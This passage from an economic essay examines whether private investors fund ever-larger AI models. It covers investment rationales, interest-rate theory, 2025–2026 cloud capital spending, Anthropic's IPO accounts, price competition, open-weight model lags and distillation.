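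The loop through better chips is slower because manufacturers have to build the chips before anyone can use them. In another loop, more capable models bring in revenue, which buys more chips and data, which improve the models again. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop can operate within a single company, without any visible effect on GDP. It is the closest of their loops to Jones's main scenario, in which profits attract the investment for the next model.

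However, the research loop could speed up without making models much more useful to customers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. They think the narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term because researchers can easily check the results. In the earlier tests, models were similarly far stronger in mathematics than in law or finance. An investor who sees research speeding up at AI companies still has to ask whether the resulting models will be better at work other people pay for.

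### Reasons to invest before there is proof

Competition may lead companies to spend more than the expected earnings of the whole industry can justify. Suppose four companies believe the first to build a superior model will earn profits worth $1 trillion, and that each has an equal chance if they all spend the same. Each can justify spending $250 billion, so together they may spend the entire trillion, even if one company working alone could have built the model for much less.

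A company with an existing business to protect has a further reason to invest. If staying out would raise the risk of losing a $2 trillion business by ten percentage points, avoiding that added risk is worth $200 billion. In an interview quoted in Maresca's post *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he expected both a race and an "overbuild".

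Households may also race to build wealth. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI will take over people's work and that the income from that work will go to households in proportion to their wealth at that time. Each household then has a reason to save more now, if only to avoid falling behind the others, and will accept low returns because its wealth will determine its share of the income.

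The other reason to invest early is that a small project can keep open the option of a large one. Say a company can spend $10 billion now on a team, a site and a power supply. The next model has a 20% chance of being superior, in which case spending another $100 billion would bring in $200 billion. If the company commits the full $110 billion today, it will lose $70 billion on average. If it spends the first $10 billion and continues only if the model is superior, it will gain $10 billion on average, so the project is worth starting even though it will probably fail.

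The same reasoning supports delaying the most expensive purchases. Land and power connections take years to obtain and keep their value fairly well, while chips lose theirs quickly. A company that wants to keep its options open should therefore secure the sites early and buy the chips late. This works less well in a race, where a rival may buy the chips while the company waits for proof.

Wachter and Wachter show that optimism about future models can justify a much larger stock of capital today. In their model, AI productivity occasionally jumps, and the chance p of another jump multiplies the expected return on capital by

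Ω = (1 − p) + p × J^(1 − α)

where J is the size of the jump and α is capital's share of income. If α is one third, a 50% chance that productivity will rise 2.7-fold makes Ω about 1.47. Companies then want about 78% more capital than they would if no jump were possible.

Wachter and Wachter also work backward from companies' planned spending to infer what they must believe. They conclude that the spending makes sense if AI productivity has already jumped 2.7-fold and may do so again. Depending on how many jumps follow, AI would add between 5 and 58 percentage points to US GDP growth over the years to 2030. But they assume that the last dollar companies invest at least breaks even. If companies are racing each other, that dollar may lose money, and the growth inferred from their spending would then be too high.

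### What interest rates should show

If investors expected AI to make everyone much richer soon, interest rates should already be high. People who expect to be rich have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can demand more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard equation:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, g is the growth of consumption, ρ is people's impatience (not the ρ used above), and σ is their willingness to shift consumption from one year to another. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Fear that AI will kill everyone also raises the rate, because people save less when they don't expect to live to use their savings.

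Explosive growth could raise real interest rates even if investors weren't certain it would happen. If they gave it a 10% chance in a particular year and expected 1% growth otherwise, the same assumptions would put that year's real rate at about 4.3% instead of 2%.

Chow and colleagues support the theory with data on inflation-linked bonds and with forecasts from 89 countries, which show that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. In an earlier post, they pointed out that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

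The link is weaker if AI changes what people can buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues concede a related exception, which is that people will keep saving if AI creates new goods they value highly, such as better medical treatments, because extra money will remain useful to them even when they are rich.

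Uncertainty also holds interest rates down, because people save more when they might end up poorer. In Wachter and Wachter's calibration, long-run growth averages about 7% a year, yet the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point, while the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points. Rates on safe bonds can therefore stay low even when investors are quite optimistic about AI, as long as they are unsure who will benefit and when.

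Long-term US government bond yields have fallen around major AI model releases, whereas the simple theory predicts a rise. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 such releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner. If the standard theory is taken at face value, these falls would mean that good news about AI lowered investors' expectations of growth or made extreme outcomes seem less likely.

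Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, which their data can't distinguish between. The gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save most of their income, which would increase demand for safe bonds. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author suggest that faster growth makes US government debt safer, because tax revenue rises with the economy much more than spending does. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. The kind of model may matter too. Andrews and Farboodi report that a follow-up to their work, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones.

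Bond yields are therefore weak evidence about whether investors expect superior models. But if the simple theory held, higher yields would greatly reduce the investment that AI companies could justify, because the investment formula includes the required return. If expected growth of 30% pushed interest rates up by 29 percentage points, the required return in the first example would rise from 10% to 39%, and the same $1 trillion of yearly earnings would justify only $1.6 trillion of capital instead of $2.9 trillion.

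## What private investors have done since 2020

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to $740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, mostly to build computing capacity for AI, even though no model is yet obviously better than people at a wide range of work. Investors hardly responded in 2020 and 2021, when Jones expected a rush of money.

### A slow start

Nine months after Jones's post, nobody had announced any of the hundredfold projects he had expected. In the comments on *Are we in an AI overhang?* he called the post "shrill" and said he regretted not having made more concrete predictions. He still saw a substantial chance that someone would reveal a model ten times as large within 18 months, but thought a hundredfold increase very unlikely in that time. Google's PaLM came close to a tenfold increase in April 2022, using about eight times GPT-3's compute to train 540 billion parameters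 on 780 billion tokens. GPT-4, which used about 70 times GPT-3's compute, appeared 32 months after Jones's post.

He wrote that one of his mistakes was assuming other people had reacted to GPT-3 much as he had. He knew nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it. He still believed companies could afford vastly larger projects, if someone could convince the people who controlled the budgets.

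Gwern recalls that many readers scoffed at the GPT-3 paper because they considered it a waste to train a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on tests. In the discussion below Jones's post, he also explained why Google's two laboratories held back. Google Brain preferred research that could soon go into products, while DeepMind expected to reproduce the brain's abilities one module at a time. DeepMind had Google's income behind it, so it never had to stake everything on one idea. OpenAI had less money and fewer staff and could not win by copying DeepMind, so it had little to lose by betting on scaling. Another participant compared the large companies to carmakers, who were slow to switch to electric cars even though the idea was easy to think of.

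By 2022 Gwern thought both laboratories had moved enormously towards scaling, but they still had trouble releasing products. ChatGPT's success late that year changed the whole industry's priorities. ChatGPT ran on a descendant of GPT-3 that was far smaller than a model a thousand times GPT-3's size, so executives were responding to its popularity more than to a large increase in model size.

### The build-out

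In October 2025, the market research firm TrendForce estimated in *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) that capital expenditure at eight major American and Chinese cloud companies would exceed $420 billion that year. This was 61% more than in 2024 and about as much as in 2023 and 2024 combined, which implies roughly $160 billion in 2023 and $260 billion in 2024. Spending therefore grew by about 60% a year while journalists were reporting that larger models no longer brought worthwhile gains.

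TrendForce then expected growth to slow to about 24% in 2026. By May it had raised its forecast to 79%, for a group that now included ByteDance (TrendForce, *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx*, 2026). By October the forecast was 106%, or $957 billion (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

The four largest American builders give a consistent basis for comparison. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists their spending plans for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion. The four companies' combined spending could pass $1 trillion in 2027, according to Wall Street forecasts reported in The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor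 Appetite for AI Spending*. The shares below assume world output of about $120 trillion.

| Year | Capital spending by the four companies | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $410 billion | 0.3% |
| 2026, planned | Up to $740 billion | 0.6% |
| 2027, forecast | More than $1 trillion | 0.8% |

Jones based his argument on Google, Amazon and Microsoft spending about $20 billion each. In 2026 the three companies plan to spend up to $595 billion combined, about ten times as much.

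Other forecasts for 2027 cover different groups. Evercore and Bank of America expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion. The ratings agency Moody's expects more than $1 trillion from Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, according to Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027*. TrendForce's forecast for its nine companies exceeds $1.5 trillion, or about 1.3% of world output. The IMF's annual report cites outside estimates of a much broader measure, worldwide private investment in AI, which could top $2 trillion in 2026, according to Gulf News' *IMF says AI could transform economic policy*.

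A good part of the increase pays for higher prices. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that memory chips would take 47% of the cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending would rise by 98% and then by 50%. If spending in 2025 was 100, it would be 198 in 2026, with 105 going to everything except memory, and 297 in 2027, with 95 going to everything else. On this forecast, all the growth in 2027 goes to memory, and much of it pays for higher prices. The 68% may be too high, since it would have the cloud companies buying nearly three quarters of the memory that TrendForce, three months earlier, had expected the whole world to buy.

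Accounting rules also affect the totals. Microsoft has lengthened the assumed life of its data centre buildings from 15 to 25 years, which will move many future leases into a category that doesn't count as capital expenditure. A company can therefore report lower capital expenditure while adding the same amount of computing capacity.

Executives say they are building to meet demand. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that even spending $220 billion would leave the company short of capacity in 2026 and probably in 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *The new maths*. Alphabet expects its spending to rise significantly again in 2027.

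### Railways, the internet and AI

Investment in data centres, computers and software made up 5.6% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2026, according to an analysis by the Dutch bank ING that Portfolio.hu's *Ez most a húsz legnagyobb kérdés 2027-re, melyekre mindenki keresi a választ* (2026) summarises. This share is higher than at the peak of the dot-com boom in 2000, but lower than the 6–7% of GDP that Britain put into railways during the mania of the 1840s.

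The 5.6% includes a lot of ordinary software and office computing. The total is about $1.8 trillion a year, so the four companies' $740 billion would be only about two fifths of it even if they built everything in the United States. The AI boom is therefore smaller relative to the economy than the comparison with the railways suggests.

ING also calculates that AI accounts for 37% of US economic growth, whereas investment in computing accounted for 16–18% between 1998 and 2000. AI's share is larger partly because the rest of the economy is growing more slowly. The US economy grew by more than 4% a year in the earlier period, so computing added about 0.7 percentage points. The IMF estimates that AI-related investment added 0.5 points in 2025.

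Railway and internet companies borrowed much of the money they used to build, and many went bankrupt in the crashes that followed. The largest AI investors are among the most profitable companies in the world and, according to ING, have paid mostly from their own funds. But railways and fibre-optic cables could earn money for decades, while ING puts the average life of an AI chip at three to six years. A data centre built ten years before its customers arrive would therefore need new chips by the time they did.

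ING expects spending to rise again in dollar terms in 2027, although the spending's contribution to growth may peak. It suggests watching for shorter hardware waiting times and cancelled or postponed projects as early signs that the boom is fading.

### Anthropic's share sale

Until October 2026, outsiders had to guess whether selling access to models could pay for building them. Anthropic then became the first specialised model developer to publish its accounts, because it wanted to sell shares to the public. The table combines figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

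| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $0.69 billion |

Serving customers cost Anthropic 15 cents per dollar of revenue in 2026, down from 88 cents a year earlier. Most of the rest goes to research on its next models. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that is an accounting charge. Investors had lent the company money in exchange for notes they could convert into shares, so the value of what it owed them rose with the value of the company.

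Anthropic sold its shares on November 18 at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), the sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any stock-market debut, and a separate placement with selected investors raised another $26 billion. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion counting the shares that employees and others have a right to receive, and at $1.1 trillion without them.

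That is a high price for a company with annualized revenue of $81 billion, based on October's sales. If investors want 10% a year on $1.5 trillion, Anthropic eventually has to earn $150 billion a year. With a profit margin of 30%, it would need revenue of $500 billion, which is about six times its October rate and equal to 1% of the world's wages. If customers paid a fifth of the wages that a model saved them, the model would have to do 5% of the world's paid work. So the shares could be worth their price even if no model meets Jones's threshold.

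Buyers also accepted very little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a company formed by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

The largest risk comes from Anthropic's computing contracts. Published totals range from $518 billion, which Reuters took from an earlier confidential draft, to nearly $900 billion in November. The totals differ because Anthropic kept signing contracts and because some count only minimum payments while others add optional capacity and estimates. About 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. But Anthropic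 can end one of its largest contracts, a deal with SpaceX's AI business worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 19% of its revenue on marketing and on fees to companies that resell Claude. At that rate, it would need about $127 billion of revenue a year to cover those expenses and the five deals, before paying any staff. That is 57% more than its annualized revenue in October. Annualized revenue rose by $10 billion that month, so Anthropic could reach $127 billion within months. But quarterly revenue growth slowed from well over 100% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when the company also returned to an operating loss.

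Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promises. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time. Goel reports in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* that Anthropic warns in the filing that it will owe many of its payments even if demand falls short. Anthropic also warns that its suppliers depend on borrowed money, so tighter credit could delay computing capacity or make it more expensive.

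Anthropic has a large reserve. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by June the company had raised $141 billion and still held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. The proceeds of the November sale would bring the total to about $237 billion, enough to cover more than two years of the estimated payments even with no revenue.

### Cash, debt and falling share prices

The companies that build the data centres have less cash to spare than they did. Of five such companies, all but Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX each spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Moody's calculates that the six companies in its analysis generated $644 billion in cash after dividends in the year to June, and expects them to invest more than $800 billion in 2026.

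They are borrowing much of the difference. Moody's puts the adjusted debt of the five largest at about $770 billion in mid-2026, little more than a year's cash flow. They have also taken on $2.8 trillion of commitments that this measure mostly leaves out, including about $1 trillion in leases on data centres that have not yet started. Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the IMF, writes in *The World Can’t Afford To Get AI Wrong* that the large cloud companies' share of new investment-grade bonds rose from less than 1% to 10% in two years.

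Most of these companies can carry more debt, but Oracle is the exception. It raised $43 billion of debt in its 2026 financial year, IT-Online reports, and in June the ratings agency S&P Global downgraded it to one notch above junk.

Shareholders have disliked the spending for most of the year. When Amazon announced in February that it would invest $200 billion, its shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading despite strong results, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amazon’s Jaw-Dropping Capex Leads Mega-Cap Tech’s $630B AI Spend Plans*. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% in July after it reported the largest quarterly profit in its history and raised its spending forecast by $15 billion.

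The falls spread in the autumn. South Korea's main share index, which depends heavily on two memory-chip makers, lost 7.6% on October 15. On October 30 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value, partly because of AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. In November the sudden departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, unsettled the market further. US indexes were at seven-month lows on the day Anthropic's shares began trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Anthropic still ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion. Investors seem to have become more selective about AI companies rather than giving up on them.

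### Whether it is a bubble

A technology can succeed while its investors lose money. Britain kept many of the railways it built in the 1840s, but people who bought the shares at their peak lost money. AI investors need revenue to grow large enough before the chips wear out. Under the previous section's rule that each dollar of capital has to earn 35 cents a year, the $740 billion for 2026 alone has to earn about $260 billion a year. Some of that can come from advertising, search and ordinary cloud services, which use the same data centres.

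Those who see a bubble also point to circular deals. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends the money on that company's servers, the company reports $10 billion of sales even though no outside customer has paid for anything. Georgieva warns that the effects of disappointing earnings at one developer could spread quickly through such an industry.

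Anthropic's accounts are fairly good evidence against the strongest version of this charge. By June it had used up less than $10 billion of the $141 billion that investors had given it, and its revenue was almost twice its computing costs, so customers were paying for most of what it bought. Its future contracts are many times larger, however, and customers would not cover most of them if sales stopped growing. Jassy's statement that demand exceeds supply has a similar weakness, because some of the demand comes from developers who are themselves counting on rapid growth, including Anthropic, whose commitment to Amazon alone is at least $110 billion.

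The wider economy has shown little return so far. *AI and the global economy* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, describes the investment surge as increasingly debt-financed and the productivity gains as uncertain and uneven. Moody's expects the clearest economic effects in 2027 to come from construction rather than from widespread productivity gains. The IMF projects that a decline in AI investment could leave world GDP 0.4% lower by 2028, according to Geo News' *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026).

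On balance, this boom has more real customers than the word "bubble" suggests, but it depends on their spending growing several times over within a few years. If that growth came late, it would hurt investors almost as much as if it never came, because they can't store computing capacity until demand catches up.

### One model and the whole industry

Jones imagined companies deciding whether to spend $1 billion on a single model. Grok 4, which exceeded his thousandfold mark, cost around $500 million to train. That is a hundred times GPT-3's computing cost, but only about 1/1,500 of what the four largest builders plan to spend in 2026 and 0.0004% of world output. The industry's yearly spending is approaching the $1 trillion that Jones thought a single model might eventually cost, but the largest models still cost far less than a substantial share of world GDP.

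Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. At the price per FLOP that xAI paid for Grok 4, a training run of that size would cost about $100 million, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in six months. The rest went to experiments, other models and Claude's work for Anthropic's own staff.

Inference is a growing part of the industry's total computing. TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) describes a shift from training large models to running agents, which need large amounts of memory. Anthropic still devotes at most 27% of its computing to paying customers, so a developer can use its computing very differently from a cloud company with billions of users.

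A data centre can train one model this month, serve customers the next and then train another, so building one is less risky than the investment Jones described. When GPT-4.5 disappointed, OpenAI could recover little of what it had spent on training the model, but the chips were as useful as before. Executives therefore had less reason to stop building data centres after a single poor result.

### Whether money waited for superiority

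Heavy investment came before any model was obviously superior to people, the reverse of the order in Jones's account. Investors largely ignored GPT-3 and began to spend heavily after ChatGPT, which was popular but could not do most jobs. The first models past the thousandfold mark came out in 2025 and were not clearly superior to people, yet the eight companies' spending rose by 61% that year. When Amazon announced its $200 billion plan in February 2026, the best agent in the original Remote Labor Index tests had done acceptable work on only 2.5% of freelance projects.

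Investors did not wait for revenue either. Anthropic's sales in 2025 were $4.6 billion, about 1% of what the four largest builders spent. In 2026, Anthropic has also put the future ahead of current profits. It says that customers want more computing than it can supply, but it has kept about two thirds of its capacity for training, research and internal use instead of selling it.

Customer demand did matter, but AI only had to be useful for a narrow range of work to create it. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from programming, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The number of customers paying it at least $100,000 a year rose from about 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 by September 2026. A useful assistant in one well-paid occupation, the fear of losing a race and the hope of better models together attracted the investment that Jones had expected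 only if models outperformed humans in many occupations.

He also predicted that if the thousandfold model disappointed, progress would slow to the pace at which hardware gets cheaper. This prediction has held up no better than his first. Investors kept funding the industry, and their money paid for much of the research through which developers found other ways to improve their models.

Jones was closer to the truth about who would pay. He had argued that private companies with large existing profits could, and they did. Because they were using their own money, their executives could keep building while shareholders sold. Most of the largest builders now have less of this freedom because they need lenders and new shareholders to fund their plans. Google, for example, announced a plan to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

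Share prices are an imperfect guide to what those outside investors think of the models. In the week of Amazon's announcement in February, they also sold shares in software companies, fearing that AI would reduce demand for subscription software. An investor can believe, without contradiction, that the models are good enough to ruin existing businesses and that the companies building them will struggle to earn their money back.

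## Whether competition takes away the profit

Outside investors will keep paying for larger models only if developers can charge customers much more than it costs to run them. Jones expected competition to prevent this eventually and end private funding somewhere between a $1 billion model and a $1 trillion one. Since then, the price of a given AI ability has fallen several-fold a year. Yet in early 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of every dollar of sales after paying to serve its customers.

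### How a price war starts

A developer pays for training once, no matter how many customers it has. Running the model costs little, and that cost rises with use. If two models are very similar, customers buy the cheaper one, so each developer gains by undercutting the other as long as the price is above the running cost.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, is obsolete after a year and costs $1 to run for every million tokens. Customers want 400 million batches of a million tokens that year. A single developer charging $6 a batch earns $2 billion above its running costs, leaving a profit of $1 billion after training. If a rival trains an equally good model and also charges $6, they split the customers, and each just recovers its training cost. But either could take the whole market by charging $5.50 and earn $1.8 billion above its running costs. The other has to cut its price too,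 and the price drops towards $1. At $2, each developer earns $200 million above its running costs and ends the year $800 million short. Neither withdraws, because the training money is already spent. But investors who expect another price war then refuse to fund the next model.

Competition takes away less of the profit when one model is better than its rival. If customers will pay $3 more per batch for the better model, its developer can charge almost $4 while the rival charges $1, and still recover its costs. A developer with a head start can also recover its costs if it is the only seller for six months and charges $6 per batch.

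In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones contrasted AI with the drug industry, which also spends heavily up front but has legal protection for what it invents. But he doubted that competition would matter soon, because there were so many human-run systems to replace that the proceeds could pay for many companies' research.

### Falling prices and rising bills

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and late 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest market price per token, because a reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more to run if it writes far more tokens. Among the models with the best combinations of score and price, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, although there was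 too little data on programming to be sure of the trend there. On the science test, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Most of this fall probably came from lower costs rather than lower profit margins. Any hosting company can sell access to an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to its running cost. Gundlach and colleagues found that the prices of open-weight models fell nearly as fast as those of other models. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attribute a threefold fall each year to better algorithms. A developer whose running cost drops by 80 cents can cut its price by the same amount and still earn as much per sale.

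Newer figures come from Mozilla, the non-profit that makes the Firefox browser and promotes open models. It estimates that output of GPT-4's quality cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs $0.40 now, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. That is a 50-fold fall, or 3.7-fold a year. Mozilla attributes much of the fall to two open-weight developers, Meta and DeepSeek, whose low prices in 2024 forced others to cut theirs. The price war Jones feared has therefore already happened for older abilities.

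Customers' bills have not fallen as fast, because customers want better models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the tests on new models stayed flat or rose, since stronger models tend to be larger and reason at greater length. Running a programming test once now costs thousands of dollars with some models.

### The price of a page and of a task

Jones's figure of $2 a page was a running cost, with no profit included. He took the electricity GPT-3 used, assumed that hardware cost five times as much as electricity, and arrived at 500 pages per dollar. He then multiplied the cost per page by a thousand. The table compares his figure with list prices, which come from thezvi for Claude Fable 5.2 and from *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) for the others. A page is 500 words, or about 670 tokens.

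| Model | Price per million output tokens | Price of a page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | 2.7 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | 1.3 cents |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $10 | 0.7 cents |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $10 | 0.7 cents |

Even the most expensive page costs about 1/75 of Jones's estimate and less than half of the 6 cents his method gives when parameters and text grow equally.

Hidden reasoning can close the gap again. A one-page answer from Fable 5.2 costs 43 cents if the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and $2 if it writes 50,000.

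The cost of a whole task is therefore more informative. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro costs four cents per task on certain tests, compared with over 80 cents for GPT-5.5 and over $1.60 for Claude Opus 4.8. Freelance projects cost far more, up to $150 per attempt on the Remote Labor Index.

The leading developers are cutting these costs too. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through a lower price and greater efficiency, and that its margins did not shrink. OpenAI competes openly on cost. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's models match Claude's best scores at a much lower price in most of the GPT-6.2 launch charts, but that OpenAI selected those charts.

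### How far behind the open-weight models are

An open-weight model is the most dangerous rival because its developer cannot stop other companies from selling it at close to running cost. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. For each major open-weight release, he counted the time since a public closed model first reached the same score on a combined index.

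| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, the same level as Claude Fable 5.1. By December 3, 2026, it was 93 days behind because no better open-weight model had come out since its release. Fable 5.2 led with 368.

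Other measurements give similar or longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months on its capabilities index. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from METR's time horizons, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months when the questions were public and eight to ten months when they were private. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer gap is probably closer to what a customer would notice on work the models haven't seen.

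Few customers can run the best open-weight models themselves. Kimi K3 is about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla lists at least 64 specialised chips for running it. The best open model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the leading model. Most customers therefore buy access from a hosting company, which also has to pay for scarce chips.

Many open-weight developers don't need to recover their training costs from model sales. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarizes an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that Nvidia releases models to sell more chips and Alibaba to attract cloud customers, while a Chinese state fund of about $8 billion supports several developers. Such companies could keep prices low for years. But some are becoming less open. Meta has moved from open-weight Llama models to a closed one, Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a stricter licence than K2, and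 companies are taking longer to release weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. RedMonk suspects that the lack of a clear way to make money is partly responsible.

### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, lets a follower acquire what the leader learned without repeating the leader's experiments. The leader has little legal protection against this, much as Jones assumed. RedMonk notes that lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's parameters, so developers instead object that distillation breaches their terms of service.

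Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. These customers probably include rival laboratories training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's sales were $33 billion in nine months, so these customers paid between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Rivals can't have paid more than that unless some went undetected. Anthropic used at least $5.9 billion of computing for training, research and internal work in six months, so copying a model looks considerably cheaper than developing one.

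If Dwarkesh is right that rivals copy data by querying public models, this distillation helps explain why open-weight models stay so close behind. It shortens a lead without removing it, because rivals can't distil a model until they have access to it. Distillation has also become a political dispute. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were distilling models illicitly, and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, according to @IT. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, published a letter opposing limits on open models, and 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed it by the end of that week. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington still want stricter measures against distillation, to widen the American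 lead.

### What developers earn

If competition had already driven prices down to running costs, developers would have nothing left to pay for research. Anthropic was roughly in that position in the first half of 2025. After paying for serving customers, marketing and resellers' fees, it kept 2% of its revenue, or about $23 million, while spending at least $1.2 billion on computing for training, research and internal use. A year later it kept 66%, or about $10.8 billion, while spending at least $5.9 billion on the same computing. The money from customers now covered that computing and a good part of the salaries.

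The operating losses, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* lists up to June 2026, show the same change.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | $13.44 |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion | $7.72 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | $1.76 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million | $0.04 |
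| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $567 million | $0.03 |

The third-quarter loss followed a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blames the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts, and on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Excluding stock-based pay and the donation charge, its margin was 15%, down from 19%.

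Price competition did less damage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, or 3.5% of third-quarter sales. Revenue grew by 47% over the same period.

Anthropic is among the most successful developers, so its accounts can't show that the average developer makes money. A price war would probably hurt the weaker companies first, and few of them publish their results.

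### Why the margins have lasted

Scarce computing is probably the most important reason. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more than it can supply. A developer that has sold all its capacity gains nothing by undercutting a rival, because it can't serve the customers it would win. If each developer in the earlier example could supply only 200 million batches, both could go on charging $6. But when computing is scarce, part of the profit goes to whoever owns the chips, as Anthropic's third quarter shows.

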